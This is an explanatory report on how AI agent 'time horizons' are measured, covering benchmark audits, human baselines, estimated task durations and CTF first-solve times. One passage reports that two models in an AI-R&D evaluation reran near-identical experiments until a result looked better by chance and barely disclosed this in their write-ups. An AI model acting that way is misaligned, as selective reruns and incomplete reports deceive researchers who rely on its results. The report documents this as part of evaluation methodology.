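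In its audit of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI investigated failures without asking anyone to solve the tasks. An automated filter first used the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts to flag 286 tasks. AI agents then examined each one inside its repository, running tests and reading nearby code to see whether a competent newcomer could have inferred any requirement missing from the instructions. The agents repeated this several times, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers judged each task from the problem, the tests and the reference solution before seeing any of the AI analysis.

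The agents and their supervisor called 200 tasks broken, fewer than the engineers' 249. The biggest disagreement was over tests that were too lenient, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%. I would trust this method more for finding tests that reject good work than for finding tests that accept bad work, because people have a reason to investigate a rejected solution but not one that passes.

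Reviewers can also check work they couldn't have produced themselves, as long as the requirements are clear. OpenAI now favours benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically to test models, because issues and pull requests were written for people who could discuss them. Developers writing a new task can state everything its tests require, although someone still has to check that they have.

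The remaining tasks, such as designing evaluations for METR, have no tests. METR's staff found none of the models' work on that task useful, but every model would also score zero if the task were broken. Designing a useful evaluation is clearly possible, since METR's staff do it for a living, but they know what METR needs. Giving a capable outsider the same instructions would be the fairest way to test whether the models failed at the job or lacked information they needed.

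## Baselines that fix the time and compare the scores

An evaluator can stop the clock on a bug fix when it works, but much research engineering has no clear finishing point. An engineer who has made a training script twice as fast can usually find another few percent, and nobody knows how fast the best possible version would be. An evaluator can set a target, as METR did when it required a 30-fold speed-up of the backtesting program, but then the task's length depends on the target chosen. The alternative is to give people and agents the same amount of time and compare their scores.

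### How the winner depends on the budget

In a July note on measures of agent ability, METR (2026) starts from two curves. The score a person reaches after spending *x* is *s*<sub>H</sub>(*x*), and the score an agent reaches is *s*<sub>A</sub>(*x*). Spending can mean hours, money or tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes). Here are two invented curves for an engineer and an agent improving the same program:

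| Time allowed | Agent's score | Engineer's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.40 | 0 |
| 2 hours | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 4 hours | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 8 hours | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 16 hours | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 32 hours | 0.65 | 1.00 |

An evaluator who stopped everyone at two hours would report that the agent scored more than twice as high as the engineer. At 32 hours, the engineer wins easily. Each doubling of the time adds 0.20 to the engineer's score and 0.05 to the agent's, so if *L* is the base-2 logarithm of the hours, the curves cross where

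$$0.40 + 0.05L = 0.20L$$

This gives *L* ≈ 2.67, or about 6.3 hours. METR calls the largest budget at which an agent still matches a person the agent's *expenditure horizon*. This horizon, like the crossing point of human and model success curves, is unstable when the slopes are similar. If the agent gained 0.15 per doubling, the curves would cross at 256 hours.

One can also convert the agent's score into the hours the engineer would need to reach it. After two hours the agent scores 0.45, which the engineer would reach in 4.8 hours. After 32 hours it scores 0.65, which the engineer would reach in 9.5. The agent is therefore faster than the engineer on a short time budget and much slower on a long one. METR thinks most tasks today follow this pattern.

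The curves also depend on what participants know about the time limit. Someone with a week may spend the first day reading and produce nothing that can be scored, while someone with a day would start coding at once. A score recorded one hour into a week-long attempt therefore understates what the same person could do if given only an hour. METR recommends telling both people and agents how long they have and how the evaluator will score them.

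Thirty-two hours can also mean either one long attempt or the best of four eight-hour attempts. In the example, the agent scores 0.65 in one long attempt. If its eight-hour attempts average 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.15, the best of four would average about 0.70, so restarting would give a higher score. But this requires a person or program that can tell which attempt is best.

### RE-Bench and its eight-hour pass mark

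RE-Bench, from 2024, makes that choice easy because agents in most of its seven machine-learning environments can run a scoring function that measures their progress exactly. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) explain this in *PaperBench*, a study of a related benchmark, and also describe RE-Bench's main result. Agents built on 2024 models did better than human experts at first but fell behind when both had more time, as in the invented curves.

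For its time horizons, METR converted these curves to a pass or a fail by using the average score of the roughly eight-hour human runs as the pass mark. A few very high scores can raise that average above what most people achieved. If five people score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 1.5, the average is 0.5 and four of the five fail. With a more even spread, about half would pass. An agent that passes an RE-Bench task has beaten the average of everyone who worked for about eight hours, including those who made no progress, whereas an eight-hour HCAST task is one that took successful people eight hours.

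A pass mark also discards information. An agent that scores 0.49 on every run gets the same result as one that never produces a working program. METR notes that comparing the agent's score with the whole human curve would be much more statistically efficient, but the evaluator would have to measure the whole curve rather than one point. The lost information seems to have mattered little for the 2025 paper, since o3 still lay above the long-run trend when Kwa and colleagues used continuous scores.

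Evaluations still commonly use a single pass mark. According to METR, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (the document that describes the model's test results) reports results on several AI research tasks where the pass mark is the score a person reached after a set time, such as 8 or 40 hours.

RE-Bench's baseliners could use AI tools, which may have raised the pass mark. If the tools made the engineer in the table 1.5 times as fast, they would raise the eight-hour score from 0.60 to 0.72, which otherwise takes 12 hours. An agent that scored 0.72 would then have matched 12 hours of unaided work but be credited with only eight, so its time horizon would be underestimated.

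The size and even the direction of this effect are uncertain. AI tools slowed experienced developers down in METR's 2025 trial, but those developers were working in large repositories they knew well. AI tools are more likely to help with RE-Bench's tasks, which are self-contained and new to the people attempting them. Either way, RE-Bench supplies so few of METR's tasks that a wrong pass mark would have a limited effect on the horizons.

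### PhD researchers against o1

PaperBench covers longer work. An agent gets one of 20 papers from a leading 2024 machine-learning conference and has to reproduce its results without looking at the original code. Starace and colleagues wrote a marking scheme for each paper with one of its authors. The 20 schemes contain 8,316 requirements, and the score is the weighted share that the work meets.

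For the human baseline, the researchers recruited eight people who had or were studying for a PhD in machine learning, from universities including Berkeley, Cambridge and Carnegie Mellon, and who had passed a technical test. Three people independently attempted each of four papers, and the researchers assigned participants the papers they felt most confident about. Participants worked part-time over up to four weeks, usually with the same type of GPU as the agents, and could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT.

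OpenAI's o1 took an early lead but hardly improved after the first hour. The people started slowly, perhaps because they were still reading the paper, and overtook o1 after 24 hours. On the three papers where the human attempts continued to 48 hours, people scored 41.4% and o1 scored 26.6%.

The people knew they had weeks, so their first-hour scores are a poor measure of what they could have done in an hour. This exaggerates o1's early lead but doesn't affect the final result. The agent's software also made a large difference. In the standard set-up, o1 could stop early and often did, and it averaged 13.2% over all 20 papers. Removing the option to stop and prompting it to work in small steps raised its average to 24.4%. Starace and colleagues compared this version with the people. Giving it 36 hours instead of 12 added less than two percentage points.

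PaperBench's participants kept timesheets, which included the hours their machines spent running experiments overnight. Someone who worked for six hours and then left a model training for ten had used 16 hours. This is fair to an agent whose time is counted the same way. But 48 hours on PaperBench may involve far less human effort than 48 hours of programming, and an employer paying for someone's time would count only the effort.

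o1 would look better in a comparison of costs than in a comparison of hours. Starace and colleagues estimate that a 12-hour run cost $400 in model fees. At an illustrative wage of $100 an hour, 24 hours of a researcher's work would cost $2,400, enough for six such runs.

### Is the best of three an expert's score?

The 41.4% comes from the best of the three attempts on each paper, which Starace and colleagues treat as an "expert" score. If the three people are a random sample of qualified researchers, the best of them will on average outperform three-quarters of that group. The score therefore reasonably represents a strong researcher, but a PhD student picked at random would score lower on average.

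The model's score was an average over three runs, so the comparison favoured the people. Correcting for this would probably not have changed the winner. Judging by the small differences between o1's repeated runs, keeping its best run on each paper would have added roughly two to five points, and the gap was almost 15.

The human score also took more than 48 hours of work per paper. Starace and colleagues graded all three attempts after a week and let only the person with the best one continue. If each person had worked 12 hours by then, the 48-hour score would have required 72 hours of work in total. Giving agents the same advantage would mean starting three runs, grading them at 12 hours and extending only the best. Choosing the best attempt adds more work, because grading one by hand took tens of hours, although an AI judge could do it for about $66.

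The person leading after a week might not have finished best, because someone who spent that week building a sound base for the experiments could have been behind at that point. Letting all three continue would have cost more, but it would have shown how much ordinary researchers differ over 48 hours, which is as useful as knowing the best score.

o1 dates from December 2024, so its failure to make progress after an hour is a poor guide to today's much stronger models. The general pattern has lasted longer, since METR still considered the human curve the steeper one on most tasks in July 2026. Presumably people now need much longer to catch up.

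### Human results that nobody timed

For the hardest research tasks, evaluators often compare agents with published human work instead of hiring experts. Owen and Bye (2026) do this in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, which presents Epoch AI's InnovationEval. They gave agents 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a better method for post-training a language model. The human baseline was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method that neither of the two main models tested had seen.

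In most such training, the model receives feedback only on whether its attempt succeeded. SDPO also uses written feedback, such as the error message from a program that crashed, to identify which parts of the attempt to change. The paper that introduced it, *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), reports how large the improvement was but gives no human working time to compare with the agents' budget.

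OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. But its method slowed training, and when Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times, its share fell to 15%. Anthropic's Fable 5 produced no useful improvement. Both models had rerun nearly identical experiments until a run scored better by chance, and they mentioned this barely or not at all in their write-ups. Human researchers can do the same, so anyone who fixes the time and compares the scores should try to reproduce the best result in fresh runs.

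These results show that the agents fell well short of a good published idea, but not how they compare with a researcher who has the same budget. SDPO became the standard because it worked, and many capable teams with 3,000 hours of computing time would also have failed to find anything as good. If one team in ten would have succeeded, an agent that failed nine times out of ten would match them. Nobody knows the real proportion, because teams seldom publish ideas that fail.

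GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, got the highest agent score by partly rebuilding the paper's method, but it still fell short of the original. The unknown amount of human effort matters less in this comparison because the agent no longer had to find the idea. The comparison is closer to PaperBench, where people and agents are given the paper at the start.

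Researchers can try to estimate the missing hours afterwards. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and contributors have achieved a 33-fold speed-up in 82 steps. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and separately had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work per 1% speed-up, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Most of that time went into ideas that failed.

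METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve an already fast version. By this estimate, $10,000 of human labor would yield an improvement of about four percentage points. METR stresses that the estimate is very uncertain, and the labor per step must vary enormously. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* notes that one step, a training method called Muon, cut the time by 21%. At the average rate of 16 hours per 1%, Muon would have taken about 370 hours, but an average over 82 steps is a poor guide to any single step.

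The word "baseline" can also refer to the human work that an agent starts from. OpenRSI, a benchmark in preview, gives agents an existing recipe for training a model and scores them against it. An agent that makes the recipe 1% better has beaten the human baseline, although a person given the same recipe might have done so in an afternoon. The improvement is real, but it can't be expressed in human hours unless someone also times a person starting from the same recipe.

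Published results are still the best available bar for judging whether an agent can improve on what anyone has done so far. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* gives the example of an AI system that made a piece of graphics-processor code used in AlphaFold, a protein-structure program, over 15% better than the best human versions. The expert engineers who had set the task accepted the result as genuine. This comparison doesn't depend on how long the human versions took to write.

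### Timing people who work with AI

Recruiting people for new unaided baselines is becoming difficult, as the refusals in METR's second developer trial showed. People who use AI are also harder to time because some run several agents at once, as Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. If a developer supervises three agents on three issues for an hour, it is unclear how much of that hour to count toward each issue.

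A single fixed task avoids that problem. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which each participant had eight hours of active work to make a script for fine-tuning (further training an existing model) run faster. METR randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

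Nobody in this comparison worked without AI, so the 1.8 is the advantage of one model over another. It was also measured at one particular score. In the invented table, the agent is 2.4 times as fast as the engineer at reaching 0.45 but half as fast at reaching 0.60. METR's July note points out that this ratio is the same at every score only if stretching one curve along the time axis produces the other. A pilot that compared the groups at their four-hour scores could have found a different speed-up.

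Random assignment prevents people from choosing the model they like best, but the groups still contain different people. If individual speeds vary by a factor of 2, as they do in METR's baselines, ten people in each group would give a 95% interval of about 1.0 to 3.3 around a speed-up of 1.8. Forty in each group would narrow the interval to between 1.3 and 2.4. Having each person do the task with both models would remove much of this variation, but people would be faster the second time because they had already seen the task.

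The pilot counts only active human time, whereas PaperBench also counted the time experiments ran unattended. This weakness in the pilot's measure will grow as agents become more independent. If someone writes one instruction, leaves for the night and returns to a finished script, only a few minutes count, however much computing the agent did. The measured speed-up could then become enormous without the work finishing any sooner. METR's July note recommends including all costs, such as those of running the experiments, which would also make it easier to compare a fast, expensive model with a slower, cheaper one.

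Evaluators could link a series of such comparisons. If a later model were 1.5 times as fast as Fable 5 on a similar task, it would be about 2.7 times as fast as Opus 4.6. But errors accumulate with each comparison. With forty people in each group, the result after five comparisons would be uncertain by about a factor of 2 in either direction, even if the speed-ups carried over perfectly from task to task.

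Such a chain still needs unaided people at one end if its result is to be stated in ordinary human hours. *We need to get serious about uplift studies*, a proposal on LessWrong, would use the hours of an unassisted engineer from 2022 as the common unit. It estimates that timing people with AI on 50 one-hour tasks would cost roughly $10,000 for each new model, and perhaps ten times as much with experts in a valuable field. Unaided times are harder to obtain. METR could ask a third group to speed up the same fine-tuning script without AI, but it would need engineers who still regularly work that way, because other engineers' times would partly reflect lost practice.

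## Durations that are estimated and not measured

Few engineers still work without AI often enough to give a fair unaided time, and hardly any can spend 200 hours on one task. Evaluators therefore give many tasks an *estimated duration*, a task length that is judged rather than timed. Where METR lacks reliable human times, it uses either expert estimates or the times from QA runs, which are attempts to check that a task works. Evaluators can also borrow the time of a similar task, sort tasks into broad duration bands, or use a language model's estimate.

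### Five substitutes for a timed run

The table ranks these substitutes from best to worst, with rough error factors. A factor of 2 means about two-thirds of the estimates fall between half and double the time a typical competent person would need.

| Substitute | Likely error on one task | Likely direction |
|---|---|---|
| QA run | 2 | Too short if the tester knows the task |
| Time of a similar task | 2 to 2.5 | Either |
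| An expert's judgement | 2 to 3 | More often too short |
| Label in a broad band | 2 to 3, but about 8 for very short tasks | Too short for newcomers |
| A language model's estimate | 3 or more | Unclear |

A QA run ranks first among these estimates because someone actually did the task. Its duration has the same random error as any single attempt, about a factor of 2 in METR's data. The bigger concern is that a tester who already knows something about the task can skip the exploration a baseliner has to do.

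Using one task's measured time to estimate a similar task's duration adds a second source of error, because the two tasks may differ in length. Suppose three people have been timed on one task in a family and nobody has been timed on a neighbouring task. The timed task's length is uncertain by a factor of about 1.5. If neighbouring tasks typically differ by a factor of 2, the estimate for the untimed task is uncertain by a factor of 2.2. The method is riskier when people tried the untimed task and failed, since that task is then probably harder than the timed one.

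Expert judgement is less reliable, but it works for tasks of any length, including those that nobody will ever attempt. Labels that give a time band are expert judgements recorded in less detail. Language models rank last mainly because few people have checked their estimates against recorded times.

### Most long tasks have no human time

Kwa and colleagues' 2025 paper used human baselines for 148 tasks and researchers' estimates for 21, all in HCAST. But most of the long tasks had no human times, and the share of estimates rose when METR released Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026.

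| | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of these, tasks with human times | 6 | 5 |
| Share without human times | 57% | 84% |

METR more than doubled the number of long tasks, but the number of those with human times fell by one. It also revised the human times for 26 tasks it kept from the original suite, without changing the definitions of 13 of them.

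These estimates came to matter more as the models improved. In early 2025, contractors had timed most of the tasks near the best model's horizon. A year later, nearly all the task lengths near Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon were estimates. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks with estimates above eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four of them reliably. If those tasks take people half as long as METR estimated, the model's horizon would be considerably shorter than 12 hours. Cotra calls many of the long times "guesstimated" and does not take the 12-hour figure literally.

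METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) warns that results become more sensitive to analysis choices as models come to solve most of the task suite. One such choice is the length assigned to each of the few tasks they still fail.

### Judging a 200-hour task

METR's November 2026 tasks go up to 200 hours, and one successful baseline of that length would cost $15,000 to $30,000 at HCAST rates. Kinniment and colleagues cover difficulty estimation and baselining in one appendix, but as Faisal noted, most of the human times are estimates.

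Nobody has much experience estimating how long a stranger would need for a five-week job, but an estimator can split the job into parts short enough to compare with timed work. Suppose ten parts each typically take 20 hours, and the actual time for each varies by a factor of 2. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel, and the total is uncertain by only about 25%.

However, the total is also biased low. Adding the typical times gives 200 hours, but the whole job would take about 250 hours on average. This is because a part that takes twice as long as expected adds 20 hours, while one that takes half as long saves only 10. The sum also leaves out the work of fitting the parts together. Cotra guesses that dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for people who can't see the whole might take two months.

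A more basic difficulty, raised by Cotra, is that many very long software projects may be bundles of tasks that each take a few weeks. One of Cotra's colleagues at METR has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time that a large team would need. A 200-hour job that five people could split perfectly would then count as 40 hours. An estimator without timings has to know whether to estimate total working time or the team's calendar time, because the two can differ by more than any likely error in judgement.

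### The test of SWE-bench Verified's labels

The developers who screened SWE-bench for OpenAI in 2024 also estimated how long each fix would take, choosing from four bands: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, and more than four hours. Of the 500 tasks that OpenAI kept, 196 were in the shortest band and only 45 were in the two bands above one hour.

Kwa and colleagues had to turn each band into a single number to calculate time horizons on this benchmark. For the shortest band they assumed 3.9 minutes, the geometric mean of 1 and 15 minutes. They then had contractors attempt some of the tasks.

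Four tasks labelled under 15 minutes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Their geometric mean is 32.9 minutes, more than eight times the length assumed for them. Two tasks labelled one to four hours took between two and three hours.

The labels were not necessarily wrong, because OpenAI had asked how long an engineer would need after spending a few hours getting to know the codebase. METR's contractors had not had that preparation, which takes far longer than a ten-minute fix. The labels describe something close to a maintainer's time, while the rest of METR's suite uses a newcomer's time.

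Adding a fixed delay to each label fits both results fairly well. If a newcomer needs about half an hour to get familiar with the code, a 3.9-minute fix takes them 33 minutes and a two-hour fix takes two and a half hours. Multiplying every label by eight would turn the two-hour fix into a 16-hour one, which would contradict the contractors' times. The delay in METR's own repository was longer, about 80 minutes, so no single correction works for every repository.

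Part of the eightfold gap comes from the number chosen to represent the band. If a prepared engineer would have needed ten minutes for each of the four fixes, the labels were correct and the contractors took about 3.3 times as long. Because the band has no lower limit, the number chosen to represent it could vary widely. In the one-to-four-hour band, an estimate of two hours is off by at most a factor of 2 if the label is correct.

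There are very few of these tasks, and the individual times in the shortest band differ by a factor of ten. They still show that an error can be large at one end of a scale and almost absent at the other. This uneven error also makes AI progress on this benchmark look too fast.

### What software estimators get wrong

Software companies have compared estimates with outcomes for decades, because they have to quote prices before the work starts. *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation* (Moløkken and Jørgensen, 2003) found that 60–80% of projects went over their estimated effort or schedule. The average overrun was 30–40%.

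An average overrun of that size would turn a 200-hour estimate into 260 to 280 hours, a smaller error than one would expect from timing a single person. Two differences suggest that METR's estimates should be less optimistic than those for company projects. Customers lengthen company projects by adding requirements halfway through, which cannot happen to a fixed benchmark task. People bidding for a contract also have a reason to quote low that METR's researchers do not have.

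A software team running late can drop a feature, and a team running ahead can add polish. This keeps the recorded effort close to the estimate and makes the estimators look more accurate than they were. A baseliner, however, has to reach the target score whatever the estimate was. Someone who wrote a task also knows the solution and can easily forget how long it would take to find.

The same expert can give very different estimates for the same task. In *Inconsistency of Expert Judgment-Based Estimates of Software Development Effort*, Grimstad and Jørgensen (2007) had seven experienced professionals estimate 60 tasks over three months, with six of the tasks appearing twice. A person's two estimates of the same task differed by 71% on average. Averaging several people's estimates reduces this noise but not any optimism they share.

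Asking for a range instead of a single estimate helps only partly, because people tend to make the range too narrow. *Better Sure than Safe?* (Jørgensen, Teigen and Moløkken, 2004) found that when software professionals gave a range they were 90% sure of, the actual effort fell inside it only about 60–70% of the time. An evaluator who uses such ranges to calculate the uncertainty of a time horizon should widen them first.

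### Whether the error grows with the task

*From Origami to Software Development* (Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, 2012), a review of research on predicting how long work takes, reports that people tend to overestimate short tasks and underestimate long ones. If this applied to METR's suite, the tasks estimated at 200 hours would take longer than that, and the best models' estimated horizons would be too short.

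But Jørgensen, Halkjelsvik and Kitchenham (2012) showed in *How Does Project Size Affect Cost Estimation Error?* that the finding depends on how researchers sort the projects. Studies that sort them by actual cost find larger overruns on large projects, while studies that sort them by estimated cost find no increase, or a decrease. Both patterns can appear in the same data simply because estimates and outcomes are imperfectly correlated.

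Even if estimates are unbiased overall, their imperfect correlation with actual times can make long tasks look underestimated and long estimates look too high. Suppose the typical task in a collection takes four hours, estimates vary as much as actual times do, and the two have a correlation of 0.8 on a logarithmic scale. Tasks that actually took 16 hours are two doublings above the typical task. Their estimates will on average be 0.8 times as far above it, or 1.6 doublings, which is about 12 hours. For the same reason, tasks with an *estimate* of 16 hours will take about 12 hours on average.

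An evaluator with untimed tasks is in the second position, because they can sort only by the estimate. The effect is strongest when the evaluator is looking for long tasks. Someone who collects a hundred proposals and keeps the ten with the longest estimates will keep some tasks that are long and some that their proposers overestimated. This selection raises the recorded lengths, while ordinary optimism lowers them. It isn't clear which effect is larger for METR's longest tasks, and the research on company projects can't settle it.

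METR could check how accurate its estimators are without hiring anyone new. People who have not seen the baseline data could estimate the durations of 30 tasks that already have human times. If individual estimates are off by a factor of 2, the average of 30 would show a shared bias to within about 13%. However, nearly all the timed tasks take less than eight hours, so a correction based on them might not hold for 200-hour tasks. Timing even three or four very long tasks would provide some evidence about that range.

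### Random errors and shared errors

Errors that differ from task to task distort a time horizon less than one might expect. The table illustrates this with the invented agent from the first section, assuming that a task's true length varies around its estimate by the factor shown, equally in either direction.

| Typical error in task lengths | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 hours | 42 minutes |
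| Factor of 2 | 4 hours | 38 minutes |
| Factor of 4 | 4 hours | 30 minutes |
| Factor of 8 | 4 hours | 21 minutes |

Errors in the estimates do not change the 50% horizon, because tasks that take longer than estimated offset tasks that take less time. They lower the 80% horizon, because some tasks with short estimates are actually long and the agent fails them. Errors of a factor of 2 have little effect even on the 80% horizon, since human time is only a rough guide to how difficult a task is for an agent.

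These figures assume a large suite. With only a few tasks near an agent's horizon, the errors may not cancel, and the measured horizon could be too long or too short.

An error shared by all the estimates does not cancel out, however many tasks the suite has. If every estimate is half the true length, every horizon is half what it should be. ErnestScribbler found the same contrast in METR's data. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times, including the rule-of-thumb estimates, widened the horizons' confidence intervals by only 14%, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

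Having one careful estimator judge every long task may therefore be worse than having several each judge some of them. A single estimator will be more consistent, but their personal optimism or pessimism will directly bias the horizon.

### Asking a language model how long people take

Models can cheaply estimate thousands of durations. *WeirdML Time Horizons* relied entirely on such estimates and found that horizons on its machine-learning tasks doubled about every five months between June 2023 and February 2026. A single exponential curve fitted the data well, which supports the trend but doesn't rule out an error common to all the estimated hours.

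*Estimating AI Productivity Gains from Claude Conversations* (Anthropic, 2025) is the largest published use of the method. Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimated how long each task would have taken a professional without AI. The average estimate was about 90 minutes, and Claude estimated that its help had cut the time by about 80%.

Anthropic checked the estimates in two ways. It first varied the wording of the question and got very similar answers, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.93 on a logarithmic scale. It then had Claude estimate the time needed for software tickets whose developers had recorded the time they spent. Claude's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the recorded times, compared with 0.50 for the estimates the developers made before doing the work.

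A rank correlation measures how well two lists agree on order. If the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.50 means that the developers would put two randomly chosen tickets in the right order about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Claude's 0.44 corresponds to about 65%, although the developers knew their projects and Claude had only the written ticket.

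Claude was nearly as accurate as the human estimators, but neither did well. Both would probably do better on METR's suite, where the tasks range from seconds to days and so are easier to rank than tickets of similar size. The test also shows why consistency is poor evidence of accuracy. Claude's answers agreed with one another far better than with the recorded times, so averaging ten of its answers to the same question would remove very little of the error.

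When a model estimates the human times for a test of other models, it may judge a task to be long because the task contains steps that models find difficult, a problem that human estimators don't have. If so, agents will fail the tasks with long estimates partly because of how the estimates were made, and success will appear to fall neatly as human time rises, even if the estimates bear little relation to how long people take. The only way to rule this out is to check the model's estimates against recorded human times, as Anthropic did.

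Chat logs add another uncertainty because the conversation may cover only part of the job. Someone who asks Claude to draft a function may spend an hour afterwards testing it and fitting it into a larger program. The conversation alone doesn't give a model enough information to determine how much of that hour to count.

### Success rates from OpenAI's own research

AI companies can estimate how long the work their staff hand to agents would take a person. OpenAI said in the September instalment of *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

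In the November instalment, OpenAI broke down success rates by estimated human time. On research tasks estimated to take a human two to four hours, agents succeeded 23% of the time in March 2026 and 46% in October. An agent can complete some tasks that take people days and still fail about half of those that take two to four hours, so the two instalments are compatible, but a duration reported without a success rate is easy to misread.

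If OpenAI misjudged durations in the same way in March and October, the tasks in the band might really take four to eight hours, but success on them would still have doubled. A change in the tasks would be more serious. OpenAI reported in September that its researchers were giving agents increasingly complex work, so the October tasks may have been harder than March tasks with the same estimated length. The true improvement would then be larger than the figures suggest.

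The rise from 23% to 46% multiplies the odds of success by 2.8, which can be converted into a rough growth rate. The invented agent's odds fall by a factor of three each time tasks get four times longer, so the same gain would require its horizon to double 1.9 times in seven months, or once every 3.7 months. This is close to the 3.6 months Faisal reports for METR's new suite, but the result would change if the odds fell faster or slower with task length.

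Naam draws a much less impressive conclusion from OpenAI's data by using the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time. Naam's comparison implies that this horizon was only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, and that OpenAI's grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. Both results could be correct if agents improved more on tasks of a few hours than in their reliability on short tasks.

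Random errors in the estimated hours can't explain much of Naam's 33-fold and 41-fold gaps, since even errors of a factor of 8 only halve the invented agent's 80% horizon. Differences in whose time was estimated could explain considerably more. If OpenAI's durations describe its own researchers, who know the code, a 12-minute task might take one of METR's contractors an hour and a half, after adding the 80-minute delay in METR's repository. Converting to contractor time would lengthen OpenAI's horizon nearly eightfold and leave a gap of about fourfold.

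## First-solve times in hacking competitions

Hacking competitions record human solve times as a by-product, so evaluators who use them don't have to hire people or guess how long tasks take. In a capture-the-flag competition (CTF), teams solve security puzzles called challenges. Each challenge hides a secret string of text, the flag, which a team submits to prove it has solved the challenge. The organisers log every submission. A challenge's *first-solve time* is the time until the first team solves it.

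First-solve times cost the evaluator nothing, and some challenges take the best teams a full day, far longer than most paid baselines last. The competitors also want to win, so they have no reason to work slowly.

### Cybench and the 11-minute limit of 2024

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) uses first-solve times to measure the difficulty of 40 tasks from four competitions held between 2022 and 2024: Hack The Box's Cyber Apocalypse, SekaiCTF, GlacierCTF and HKCERT CTF. The times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes, spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale. Earlier benchmarks drew on student competitions and measured difficulty by the points organisers gave each challenge before anyone had tried it.

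Eight models from 2024 each had one attempt at every task, with at most 15 steps. Among the tasks they solved, the longest first-solve time was 11 minutes. Together, the models solved 73% of the tasks with first-solve times of 11 minutes or less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the most, at 17.5% of all tasks.

Some models solved harder tasks when the researchers split the tasks into guided steps. With this guidance, GPT-4o solved a task with a first-solve time of 52 minutes, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also had three attempts and a more flexible terminal, solved one with a first-solve time of just over two hours. The human teams had no such guidance, so the unguided figure of 11 minutes is the fairer comparison.

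The sharp cut-off at 11 minutes suggests that first-solve times rank tasks well by how hard they are for AI. But these times could still be far from the time an expert would normally take.

Peters (2025) notes in *extending cyber task horizons* that in November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 solved about 82% of Anthropic's subset of Cybench on the first attempt. The subset was therefore of little use for comparing the stronger models of 2026.

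### How much faster the first team is

How much faster the first team solves a challenge than a typical team depends on how many teams try it. Suppose *n* teams work independently. If *F*(*t*) is the proportion of teams that would finish by time *t*, the chance that nobody has finished by then is (1 − *F*(*t*))<sup>*n*</sup>. The median first-solve time is the time at which this chance falls to one half, so *F*(*t*) = 1 − 2<sup>−1/*n*</sup>.

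If times are log-normal and one standard deviation is a factor *s*, the ratio of the first-solve time to the median team's time is

$$\frac{t_{\text{first}}}{t_{\text{median}}} = s^{\,\Phi^{-1}\left(1-2^{-1/n}\right)}$$

where Φ<sup>−1</sup> converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations above or below the median. With 100 teams, the proportion is 0.69%, which is 2.46 standard deviations below the median. If *s* is 2, about the spread in METR's baselines, the fastest team takes 2<sup>−2.46</sup>, or 0.18, of the median time.

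| Teams that try the challenge | First-solve time as a share of the median | First-solve time if the median team needs 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35 | 2 hours 50 minutes |
| 100 | 0.18 | 1 hour 27 minutes |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 52 minutes |
| 4,000 | 0.08 | 40 minutes |

The last row is realistic for a big event. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports that 8,129 teams registered for Cyber Apocalypse in March 2025 and 3,994 solved at least one challenge. The competitors ranged from casual players to professionals, so their times probably varied by more than a factor of 2. With a factor of 3, the fastest of 1,000 teams would take 3% of the median time.

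The calculation assumes that the teams' times are independent. If 1,000 teams came from 100 clubs, and teams from the same club always finished together, the fastest time would be no faster than expected from 100 independent teams. Sharing hints between teams also reduces the effective number. The log-normal curve may exaggerate how fast the very best teams can be, because everyone needs some time to read the challenge and type a solution. Many teams in a large event never open the harder challenges. These effects all make the real gap smaller than the table suggests for a given number of registered teams.

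Even so, the same challenge would have very different first-solve times in different competitions. According to the table, the first solve would take less than half as long with 4,000 active teams as with 100. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, saying that the 52-minute task is hard to compare with the 11-minute ones because it came from a different competition.

The correction also makes the models' 2024 result considerably more impressive. If 100 to 1,000 teams tried the challenges with 11-minute first-solve times, the median team would have needed between an hour and an hour and 40 minutes.

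### Teamwork and the starting clock

A first-solve time is a team's elapsed time, which can be much less than the total time its members worked. Cyber Apocalypse had 18,369 registered players in 2025, an average of 2.3 per team. If four people work together on a challenge and solve it in two hours, the log shows two hours, even though they did eight hours of work. An evaluator who treats the logged time as one expert's time underestimates how long the task takes.

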